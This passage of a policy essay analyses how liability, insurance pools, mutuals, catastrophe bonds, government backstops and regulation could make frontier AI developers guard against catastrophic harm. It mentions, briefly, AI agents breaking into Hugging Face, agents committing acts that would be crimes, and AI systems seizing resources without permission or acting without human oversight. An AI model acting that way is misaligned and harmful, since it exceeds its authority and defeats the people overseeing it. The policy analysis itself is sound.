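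The largest developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars and can pay a $1 billion claim themselves. A $1 billion requirement would therefore not make them buy insurance under the rule Shavell studied, which lets a firm count its own assets. If the law required them to buy it anyway, insurers would pay claims that the developers would otherwise have paid themselves. Safety would improve only if the insurers were better than the developers at spotting and preventing danger. Compulsory cover in amounts that insurers can now provide thus makes more sense for start-ups and specially created subsidiaries than for wealthy parent companies.

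Insurers are reluctant to offer more because a few companies' models now run inside thousands of businesses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* attributes over 80% of deployments to three providers. Insurers normally rely on their customers having accidents at different times, but a defect in one model could produce thousands of claims at once.

Much of the available insurance covers companies that use AI, not those that build it. OpenAI's standard contract limits what it owes a business customer to the fees paid over the previous twelve months. The customer's insurer may then pay for an accident that only OpenAI could have prevented, without having been able to inspect the model. An insurance mandate meant to change how developers behave would have to apply to them.

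### Would stricter liability make AI uninsurable?

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect fears about whether AI risks can be insured to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They predict that policies expressly covering AI will grow the way cyber insurance did, which went from very little to a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They may well be right, but a profitable market does not necessarily make anyone safer, and according to Schwarcz and Wolff, cyber insurance did not.

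Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, is more cautious about expanding liability. Many scholars favour strict liability for companies that sell AI because victims will struggle to prove negligence, and these scholars expect the companies' liability insurance to compensate victims efficiently. Geistfeld argues that this reasoning is biased towards strict liability because it overlooks the consequences of expanding liability. Insurance would likely cost more, because insurers would also have to pay for accidents that reasonable care could not have prevented. If insurers could not estimate how many of these accidents there would be, they might charge much more or withdraw.

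Strict liability could also make insurance easier to price, as Trout argues, because insurers would no longer have to guess what a jury will consider careless. Which effect is larger probably depends on the type of harm. For frequent injuries, insurers can soon learn how many claims to expect, so removing disputes over fault should help them. For a first catastrophe, uncertainty about its probability and size is likely to matter far more than uncertainty about the verdict.

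If insurers withdraw, compulsory insurance becomes a ban on the activity. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance. In 2012, the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports fell sharply. Weil accepts a milder version of this for AI, arguing that the system is working if a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford its premium. That is true when the premium reflects the danger, but not when it mainly reflects the insurer's ignorance of it. If a legislature required $50 billion of cover or assets today, only developers that already had nearly all of that money could operate, since the policy OpenAI reportedly holds would supply less than 1% of it.

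## Who can stand behind losses that no insurer will cover?

An insurer that covers a 0.1% yearly chance of a $200 billion disaster expects to pay $200 million a year. But it needs to have the whole $200 billion available if the disaster happens, and its investors want a return for putting that much at risk. If they want 5% a year more than safe investments earn, the insurer has to add $10 billion to the yearly premium, 50 times the expected loss.

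Shared AI models make the capital problem worse. If 1,000 companies each have an independent 1% yearly chance of losing $100 million, their insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $1 billion, and will get more than 20 less than once in 500 years. If the losses would all come from one flaw in a shared AI model, the average is still $1 billion a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of losing $100 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that a crash in AI shares would shrink insurers' investments.

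Nobody knows how likely catastrophic losses are, so the insurer that most underestimates the danger can offer the lowest price. Insurers who understand this add a large margin to their prices or exclude the risk. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism, and airlines and builders could no longer get the insurance their loans required. Flights and major construction projects stopped.

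### Price-Anderson

American nuclear power has had an arrangement for such losses since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes its layers:

| Damage to the public | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | Private insurers, under a policy that the owner must buy for each site |
| From there to about $16.3 billion | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $165.9 million per reactor |
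| Anything more | Nobody, unless Congress provides the money |

Owners paid an average of about $1.5 million per site for the first layer in 2025, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors. They pay for the second layer only after an accident, through what the law calls retrospective premiums. They owe at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so paying the full charge would take almost seven years. In return for the cap on their liability, owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

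No American accident has yet required money from the second layer. The most expensive, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, half of the first layer's limit at the time. The Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011 has cost the public more than $90 billion. Liability for a similar American accident, with three reactors failing at one site, would be capped at $47.8 billion.

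### Hostages of each other

An owner whose single reactor causes $16.3 billion of damage pays about 1% of it through the second layer. The owners of the other 94 reactors pay nearly all the rest. If every reactor had a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of such an accident, the expected charge would be about $1.6 million a year per reactor, and less than $17,000 of that would be for accidents at the owner's own reactor. The second layer therefore gives owners good reason to worry about safety at other plants but little reason to improve their own.

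Devanney, who blogs in favour of nuclear power, argues that the industry began to police itself because plant owners realised after Three Mile Island that they were one another's insurers. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced operators to inspect every plant. Membership is voluntary, but Devanney says an owner outside INPO would find it almost impossible to buy insurance. The Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits INPO's success to harsh but private peer reviews and the involvement of every company's top executives. A year after the accident, US reactors ran about 60% of the time, and by the late 2000s they ran over 90%.

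These figures can't show how many accidents INPO prevented, because running time measures reliability better than safety and the NRC was inspecting the same plants. Liability also may not have been the main motive for founding INPO. Three Mile Island cost the other owners nothing under Price-Anderson, because the first layer covered it. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) instead stresses the fear that another accident would shut down the whole industry, and quotes a utility's chief executive telling his peers that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee".

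That fear was realistic because the country could make electricity in other ways. Banks had less to fear, since governments consider finance essential. Regulators also controlled what nuclear plants could earn, so the plants' owners gained little by taking risks. An AI developer can gain a great deal by releasing a model early. The threat of a general shutdown also becomes less credible as the economy depends more on AI.

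### What the cap is worth

Critics see the cap as a subsidy. Writing for the Cato Institute (2002), the economist Anthony Heyes argued that owners benefit every year from not having to insure against damage above the cap, whether or not an accident happens. He thought the cap must also weaken their incentive to prevent the worst accidents. He granted that an owner would still lose its plant and reputation, and that regulators might stop it from cutting corners, though he had little faith in them.

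Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets owns one reactor, which has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. Halving that chance is worth $5 million a year to the public. With unlimited liability and no insurance, it would save the company only $500,000 a year, because the company can't lose more than its $10 billion. Under Price-Anderson, it saves the company about $8,300 a year in expected retrospective charges, plus perhaps $25,000 in premiums if the insurer notices the lower risk. Price-Anderson's liability cap makes a weak incentive much weaker, but its pool raises the amount victims can collect from $10 billion to $16.3 billion.

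Estimates of the subsidy differ more than fiftyfold. Heyes reports that Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at up to $33 million per reactor per year, in 2001 dollars. The federal Energy Information Administration's figure was about $30 million in 1991 dollars, according to Grist. Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in Dubin and Rothwell's work and got an estimate about a tenth as large. Heyes then told readers to trust neither estimate. Both studies inferred the cost of a catastrophe from the premiums insurers charge for smaller accidents, which assumes that insurers know the true odds.

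The lowest figure, about $600,000, comes from the Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, which used engineering studies of accident risk instead of premiums. Its main example is an accident that costs $500 billion and happens three times in 100 million years. That averages $15,000 a year, so either the rest of the $600,000 comes from accidents the paper does not describe or one of the figures is wrong. The office concluded that even a subsidy ten times larger would equal only 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

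The size of the private layer is also open to question. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, points out that owners can buy far more cover for damage to their own plants than the industry says is available for harm to others. The second layer depends on owners being able to pay retrospective charges, and a critical report in the NRC's files warns that companies that own reactors through subsidiaries might leave taxpayers to pay them. New designs may weaken the pool further, because reactors below 100 megawatts pay nothing into the second layer.

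### Five developers

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a similar pool for AI. He models it on state guaranty funds, through which solvent insurers pay the customers of an insurer that has failed. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other developers would owe the rest, with each one's share based on how risky it was.

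The table adds four richer companies to the earlier example, in which a developer, here called E, has $5 billion and could cause $200 billion of harm. E chose a $10 million safety regime with a 1% risk of disaster over a $200 million regime with a 0.1% risk. Suppose E is liable for any disaster it causes.

| Developer | Assets | Share of E's unpaid damages | Payment if E causes the disaster | Expected gain if E adopts the $200 million regime |
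|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 billion | 40% | $78 billion | $702 million |
| B | $200 billion | 30% | $58.5 billion | $527 million |
| C | $100 billion | 20% | $39 billion | $351 million |
| D | $50 billion | 10% | $19.5 billion | $176 million |
| E | $5 billion | – | $5 billion | loss of $145 million |

E's own incentive stays the same, because it loses $5 billion in a disaster with or without the pool. But the other four would together gain almost $1.8 billion from a change that costs E $145 million. Even D could pay for the change alone and come out ahead. Each would prefer that one of the others paid, although four companies should find it easier to agree than a large group would.

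Friedman expects developers to respond by agreeing on safety practices and outside audits, and by sharing tools that detect or restrain dangerous behaviour in models. A developer liable for its rivals' disasters has a reason to give such tools away.

Careful companies would still pay for careless ones. A could cover its own $200 billion disaster, so at that size the pool's only benefit is to protect the public from E, at the other companies' expense. Friedman would charge safer developers less, but the measures he suggests are computing power, model size and AI revenue, which mostly track company size, so D would get no credit for better containment. If the score did reflect safety and D halved its score, its bill for E's disaster would fall from $19.5 billion to about $10.3 billion.

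The pool can also weaken E's incentive, depending on when it starts to pay. Under Friedman's simplest rule, the pool pays only after E has spent all its own money. But he worries that this could destroy a company on the verge of an important safety discovery, so he considers having the pool pay sooner, perhaps with the other developers' payments treated as loans. If E owed only the first $1 billion and never repaid the rest, even the $10 million regime would save E no more than it cost.

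Competition law is another difficulty. E's rivals would want to see its test results and release plans to judge its risk. An agreement to delay a launch for safety also looks much like an agreement to limit supply. US courts weigh the benefits of many such agreements against the harm to competition. Friedman thinks courts would uphold genuine safety agreements, but he would still write an exemption into the statute. The exemption would need limits, because four large developers could use safety standards to keep a small rival out of the market.

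The industry may also be too small to cover such losses. The five developers have $655 billion between them, about 4% of the $16 trillion that COVID-19 was expected to cost the United States. A disaster would probably reduce the value of every AI company just when they had to pay for the damage. Foreign developers might not pay at all, because liability systems mostly stop at national borders, as *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) emphasises. If courts rarely hold developers liable, as Friedman acknowledges, their rivals have little to fear from sharing that liability.

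### An insurer owned by its customers

Under Friedman's plan, developers would have a reason to inspect one another but no automatic right. A mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders, can make inspection a condition of cover. The nuclear industry's mutual is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. It is the only supplier of the $1.06 billion in clean-up and property cover that the NRC requires at each site. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the mutual as critical to the industry's self-regulation and suggests something similar for frontier AI developers. Friedman notes that large American law firms have formed mutuals even though they compete with one another. He suggests that an AI mutual could offer basic cover to any member that met minimum standards, and more cover to members that did more for safety.

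A mutual with five members has very few parties to spread risk across. Suppose each member has a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion claim. Fair premiums would be $100 million a year each, so the mutual would need 20 years to save enough for one claim, with a 63% chance of a claim before then. Members would have to put in billions at the start or promise to pay later, as reactor owners do. They would also have to be willing to refuse cover to a fellow owner, knowing that they would be inspected too.

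### Catastrophe bonds

Investors in financial markets have far more money than insurers. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose that AI developers sell catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors hand over money, which a separate company holds in safe assets, and the developer pays the investors a high rate of interest. If a defined catastrophe happens, the money pays for the damage and the investors lose it.

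Reti and Weil guess that investors in the bonds would lose 2% of their money a year on average and would demand 10% to 14% a year in return. At those rates, five developers each paying $10 million a year could get $350 million to $500 million of cover. The developers would be paying five to seven times the expected loss, and the bonds would cover at most 0.25% of a $200 billion disaster. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

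To encourage care, each developer's rate would depend on an independent index of its safety practices. With $100 million of bonds, lowering its rate from 14% to 10% would save a developer $4 million a year, enough to pay for some extra testing but not for the $200 million regime. Larger bonds would strengthen the incentive.

It is hard to define the event that should make the bonds pay. Waiting for a court award would tie the payment to the right harm and company, but victims might wait years. Payment could instead follow a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources without permission. That would release the money quickly, but the bonds might not pay after a real disaster, or might pay after a harmless incident. A third option is to pay when AI losses across the industry pass some total. Nobody would have to prove whose model was responsible,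 but one careless developer could use up everyone's cover. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, for example by setting the money aside after a technical failure and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

Another problem is that an AI catastrophe would probably sharply lower technology share prices, so investors could lose money on their bonds and their shares at once. Investors like hurricane bonds because hurricanes have little effect on share prices. Reti and Weil reply that investors could bet against technology shares, and that a lack of buyers for the bonds at a plausible price would itself be a warning. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is less hopeful about learning from prices, because developers know much more about their models than investors do and someone would still have to assess each developer. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

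### The government

After the 2001 attacks, Congress persuaded insurers to cover terrorism again by promising to share the losses. Insurers must offer the cover to businesses, which can decline it, and the Treasury pays part of the losses from an attack (InsureReinsure, *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*, 2026). When the programme lapsed briefly in December 2014, exclusions took effect automatically and cover disappeared across the country, according to the Office of Senator Crapo's *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*. On 8 December 2026 the House approved a seven-year extension, which now needs the president's signature (Hemenway, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*, 2026).

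The programme has kept insurance available, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls it a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it has led to moral hazard. The same design would be riskier for AI, because a developer decides how to train, test and release its model, while the owner of an office tower can do only a little to prevent a terrorist attack. Tran also questions why the public should underwrite private AI companies, whose products do not clearly benefit everyone in the way vaccines do.

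One answer is that the public already does, because a government can't credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a vital industry collapse. It may as well charge for that help. Trout proposes that the government insure developers against losses no private insurer will cover and charge each a fee in proportion to its risk. The money would go back to the industry to fund research on reducing those risks. The fee would work like the advance charge for expected harm discussed earlier, which led E to choose the $200 million regime, and would be open to the same errors in estimating risk. If a developer simply got its own fee back, the fee would no longer give it a reason to take care.

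### Before anyone has to pay

The arrangements differ most in what developers pay while nothing has gone wrong.

| Arrangement | What developers or owners pay beforehand | Who pays after a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson | Premiums for the first $500 million | Insurers, then all reactor owners, up to the cap |
| Shared residual liability | Nothing, unless they fund safety work or insurance | The developer at fault, then its rivals |
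| Mutual insurer | Premiums and starting capital | The mutual |
| Catastrophe bonds | Interest | Investors |
| Terrorism-style backstop | Premiums to private insurers | Insurers and the Treasury |
| Trout's government cover | A fee based on risk | The Treasury |

A $655 billion pool gives its members a reason to prevent a $600 billion disaster but no further reason to prevent a $6 trillion one, because they would lose everything either way. They might pay no damages at all after a disaster that stopped the courts from working. For losses like these, the law can deter developers only through what they pay or give up beforehand. A $16 trillion loss with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 has an expected cost of $1.6 billion a year. Five developers paying a total of $50 million for bonds would pay about 3% of that. If a mutual or a government refused to cover a dangerous release, it could cost the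 developer much more, since the developer would have to give up the profit from the release or find a safer way to earn it.

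## When should regulation replace or accompany lawsuits?

A government can also require precautions directly, through rules, licences or inspections that apply before any harm occurs. This ex ante regulation binds firms whether or not they could pay for a disaster. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared it with liability on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers could pay for the harm, whether they might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

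Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, so it works better when the firm knows more about the danger than a regulator does. It also tends to cost less to run, because courts act only after harm, while inspectors have to visit safe firms too. Regulation works better when firms could not pay for the harm or would probably never face a suit.

### A car accident, PFAS and an AI catastrophe

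Liability suits most everyday driving decisions because drivers know how tired they are and how wet the road is, and no regulator could write rules for every such moment. The victim also usually knows who hit them, and insurance usually pays at least part of the damages. A simple rule can prohibit things that are dangerous whoever does them, such as speeding past a school.

DuPont knew far more about PFAS than the regulator did, which favours liability on the first ground. But a firm uses its knowledge to protect people only if it has reason to, and DuPont's executives could expect to escape suit, or at least to pay decades later. Because the makers have so far been able to pay, the case for regulation rests on secrecy and delay. The most useful rules are therefore those that make companies test their chemicals and report the results.

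Frontier AI developers also know more about the risks than any regulator does, though Ramakrishnan points out that nobody yet understands some of the worst ones well. A developer could not pay for a large catastrophe, and might avoid liability for a smaller one if nobody could trace it to a particular model. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* argues that lawsuits are better than rules for very unlikely events because they may cost less to run. That makes sense for a small hazard found in millions of gardens, but much less sense for a huge one controlled by a few companies. A draft federal bill would give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) $100 million a year, up from $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. That budget would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $200 billion disaster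 by 0.05 percentage points.

### Why both can beat either alone

Most dangerous activities are subject to both regulation and liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) explains why using both can make sense. Firms differ in how much harm they could do, but the regulator cannot tell them apart, so it sets one standard that is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Under strict liability, firms that could do more harm take more care, but all of them take too little if they might escape suit or could not pay for all the harm they cause.

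In Shavell's example, firms could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. The best single standard, used alone, makes each spend $86.12 on care, which is right for a firm that could do $55,000 of harm. If firms are also liable, the best standard is often lower:

| Each firm's assets | Chance of a suit after harm | Best standard alongside liability | Firms that spend more because of the standard |
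|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that could do less than about $31,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All |

In the first two rows, liability already makes the more dangerous firms exceed the standard, so the regulator can lower it and save the safer firms some money. In the last row, liability is too weak to make any firm do more than the standard requires, so regulation alone would work just as well.

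The savings from adding a standard to liability vary widely. In the last row, the standard lowers the average cost of care and harm from about $99 per firm to $96. In the other two rows, it saves less than 20 cents. Rules add most where liability is weakest, and when a loss is many times larger than a firm's assets, almost all the deterrence in the model comes from regulation.

Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something about the danger that firms do not. Suppose each firm in the first row expects an extra $10,000 of harm from a shared cause. If the true figure is $20,000, the best standard rises from $70 to $81. If it is zero, it is best to set no standard, because fear of lawsuits already makes firms too careful. Regulation is therefore more useful for rare accidents if firms tend to dismiss them, provided the regulator does know better.

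### When nobody knows what a court will demand

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that uncertainty about the legal standard can justify using both systems even if every firm can pay and every victim sues. Under negligence, a firm that is slightly unsure how much care a court will require takes too much. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) showed in an earlier version of the paper that great uncertainty leads the firm to take too little care, because courts may excuse careless firms or hold careful ones liable. They give genetic engineering as an example of a technology too new for anyone to predict the legal standard.

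The next table adds a basic level of care to Shavell's example, in which an accident does harm of 100. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 70% chance that a court would require no care, a 15% chance that it would require basic care, a 13% chance that it would require moderate care and a 2% chance that it would require high care.

| Care taken | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Total cost to society | Firm's expected cost, negligence alone | Firm's expected cost if a rule also requires basic care |
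|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 4.5 | Illegal |
| Basic | 1 | 13% | 14 | 2.95 | 7.5 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 13 | 3.2 | 3.67 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 14 | 6 | 6 |

The firm would take basic care without the rule. The rule requires only basic care, but it leads the firm to take moderate care, which is best for society. The firm learns from the rule that no court will accept less than basic care, so it now sees a 43% chance, up from 13%, that a court will demand moderate care.

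This depends on how the firm interprets the rule. If it concludes that a court that would have excused a firm for taking no care will now be satisfied with basic care, its expected costs for basic and moderate care stay at 2.95 and 3.2, and it does only what the rule requires. Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on what they assume about the firm's interpretation. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 1998) adds a further, mild assumption to complete the argument. The model also implies that a rule makes matters worse if fear of liability already leads firms to take too much care.

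*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives another reason to combine the two: damages cannot fully compensate someone who has died or been seriously injured.

Economists have developed this theory much further than they have tested it. *Regulation and the Law of Torts* lists one direct empirical study, Pierre Bentata's 2014 work on liability and environmental regulation in France. Two studies discussed earlier provide indirect evidence. Plants polluted more after the *Bestfoods* decision, although federal waste rules stayed in force. Michigan's fuel tanks leaked less once premiums reflected their risk, even though inspectors were already visiting many of the sites. In both cases, a financial incentive reduced pollution beyond what regulation achieved alone. Neither study shows how much regulation adds to liability, and both concern routine pollution.

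### Liability instead of new rules

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield". *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent accused the companies of warning about a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking the government to take over their liability. He said they could slow down whenever they wanted, and he held OpenAI's management responsible for its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. According to Stanciuc, he also told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. Eastland reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, likewise argues that existing liability laws would work better than new rules.

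Bessent is right that immunity would weaken the companies' incentive to be careful. But Congress could regulate AI developers and still leave them fully liable, because American law usually lets victims sue a company that has complied with safety regulations.

Liability is also weakest against the danger Bessent was talking about. No courts would be left to award damages after human extinction, and once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a developer, the developer loses nothing more if it is larger. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability cannot adequately motivate care against harms large enough to bankrupt the developer. Weil, who wants AI policy to rely primarily on liability, agrees that existing tort law is inadequate for very large harms.

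A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful rival. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both called for government action that covers the whole industry.

Existing law may not cover even much smaller harms. Weil told Bloomberg that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". It is also unclear how courts would divide responsibility between the developer and the business using the agent.

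The administration has relied on more than lawsuits. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if AI models get out of hand. On 9 October, his new AI task force told companies that they must disclose incidents immediately and fix any harm. This requirement is close to a regulation, but the task force did not specify the penalty for ignoring it.

### Centrepiece or gap-filler?

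Scholars were debating this before these incidents. In 2024, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until the government could regulate frontier AI properly. According to Weil's summary, they thought tort law could not deal adequately with very large harms, might develop too slowly, and might not restrain developers who irrationally ignored the danger. They also feared that strict liability would hinder innovation.

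Weil replied that tort law should be the main way to govern AI. Developers take too many risks because other people bear most of the harm, and liability corrects this directly. Governments can tax carbon emissions because every tonne does about the same damage, but nobody can measure the risk of a particular AI system well enough to tax it. Harm from AI will also often be easier to trace to a developer than climate damage is to trace to an emitter.

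Weil's best argument for liability is that developers who expect to pay for any harm they cause have reason to look for new safety methods. A regulator can require established practices, but nobody knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably safe, so no regulator can write the necessary rules. Weil adds that developers who expected to be liable would adopt clearly worthwhile precautions even without a rule requiring them.

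That last claim fails for a developer with too little money. In the $200 billion example, the developer with $5 billion declined a $200 million safety regime that would have prevented $1.8 billion of expected harm. Weil therefore also needs punitive damages for near misses and compulsory insurance. The Supreme Court has restricted such damages, and Weil acknowledges that compulsory insurance is partly ex ante regulation. He also wants legislatures to settle the liability rules early, since courts might move too slowly.

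Weil accepts that some harms need policies other than liability. Suppose Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese developers learn from them and catch up, and OpenAI responds by releasing a system too early. No court would hold Meta liable for the resulting accident, so Weil thinks some direct regulation of published models may be justified. He thinks regulation may also be justified to protect models from hackers who work for foreign governments, because developers may be unable to stop them however large their liability.

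### Why Ramakrishnan changed his mind

A month after Weil's reply, Ramakrishnan argued in a *Wall Street Journal* article, "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", that detailed regulation might be premature because researchers knew little about AI safety and no highly dangerous capabilities had emerged yet. In his 2026 article, he calls ex ante regulation urgent because dangerous capabilities are now emerging while understanding is still poor. He cites Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that a new model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

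He still thinks negligence is the best basis for lawsuits, but he would now rely on them less, partly because fear of liability can discourage developers from investigating their models. He wants the law to require those investigations and to give government officials or independent experts the power to check them before anyone is hurt.

Weil and Arnold draw the opposite conclusion from uncertainty. They argue that liability is especially useful when nobody knows which precautions work, because it lets companies experiment and postpones the hardest judgments until more facts are available. This is a good reason not to make every developer use a particular safeguard, but a much weaker reason not to require tests and disclosure, which would reduce the uncertainty. Waiting for more facts is also dangerous when they would come from a catastrophe.

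### Rules that help people sue

California, New York and Illinois have begun with rules about information. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) for the New York and California laws, and from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) for the Illinois audits.

| State law | Main requirements for large frontier developers | Status |
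|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

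New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company the law covers. For a rich developer, the evidence these laws create may matter more than the fines.

SB 53 requires developers to publish how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A developer that has published a plan for preventing such behaviour would struggle to argue in court that it was unforeseeable.

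Frameworks also let plaintiffs compare developers' precautions. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable rival used, if the precaution might have prevented the catastrophe. Plaintiffs could use the rival's published framework to show what precautions were feasible.

An incident report can reveal who caused a harm. In the earlier example of a $100 million cyberattack using published weights, victims had a 10% chance of tracing the model. If reports raised that chance to 50%, the developer's expected payment under strict liability would rise from $10 million to $50 million. A report helps only if someone who can sue has access to it. The draft federal bill would let state attorneys general receive the information that companies do not publish, which could help the officials already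 suing OpenAI.

Audits could supply some of the independent expertise that plaintiffs struggle to find. Defendants may also present their compliance as evidence of reasonable care, which is fair if the audit was thorough and covered the danger that caused the harm.

Weil and Arnold warn that information alone may change little. Scientists have understood climate change for decades, but fossil fuel companies kept selling their products because they did not have to pay for the damage.

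### Rules that protect developers from suits

A safe harbour rule protects a company from liability if it meets a stated standard. California's SB 813 would have protected developers that met standards set by a private organisation with the state's approval. Weil reported in July 2026 that the bill had failed but that similar proposals were likely to return.

The next table covers the earlier AI developer that could cause a $200 billion disaster and a richer one with $50 billion in assets. Liability is strict, and the standard requires the $50 million safety regime.

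| Developer's assets | Risk with liability alone | Risk with a compulsory standard and liability | Risk if meeting the standard gives immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| $50 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Immunity improves the poorer developer's behaviour because buying the $50 million regime frees it from liability, as it would under negligence. But the richer developer abandons the $200 million regime it had chosen because of liability. A compulsory standard without immunity improves the poorer developer's behaviour just as much and preserves the richer one's extra care. Immunity would do less damage if the standard were high enough, but nobody yet knows how high that should be.

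Federal law could also weaken suits by pre-empting, or overriding, state law. The draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would turn the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into national ones. According to the June 2026 explanation from Trahan's office, it would override state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models, but would preserve product liability and other common-law claims, so victims could still sue. The override would expire after three years, and state attorneys general could still enforce the safety requirements. Trahan has also drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Together, the two drafts would combine regulation with strict liability.

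The bill's successor, the FRONTIER Act, entered the House in July 2026. It would make the largest developers hire independent verification organisations, private companies that the government licenses to assess how well developers manage risk. Supporters argue that private specialists understand the technology better than a government agency does and can update their standards faster.

Weil objects that a developer would usually choose and pay its own verifier, which would then have reason to be lenient to keep the business. Credit-rating agencies faced the same pressure before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could shop around for a favourable rating. Under the federal draft, CAISI would license the verifiers, but to catch a lenient one it would need much of the expertise that supporters say government lacks. Product certification works better because the customer who wants a safe appliance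 is usually the person it might injure, whereas many victims of an AI disaster would have bought nothing from the developer. A regulator could reduce the pressure to be lenient by assigning verifiers itself and paying them from a common fee.

The harm a lenient verifier can do depends on how much its approval protects a developer in court. Under SB 813, approval could have defeated a victim's claim outright. Connecticut adopted a milder version in spring 2026, a pilot programme of several years in which the state may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates will help a company defend itself without giving it full immunity, so a victim can still win but may have to persuade the jury that the verifier was wrong as well as that the developer was careless.
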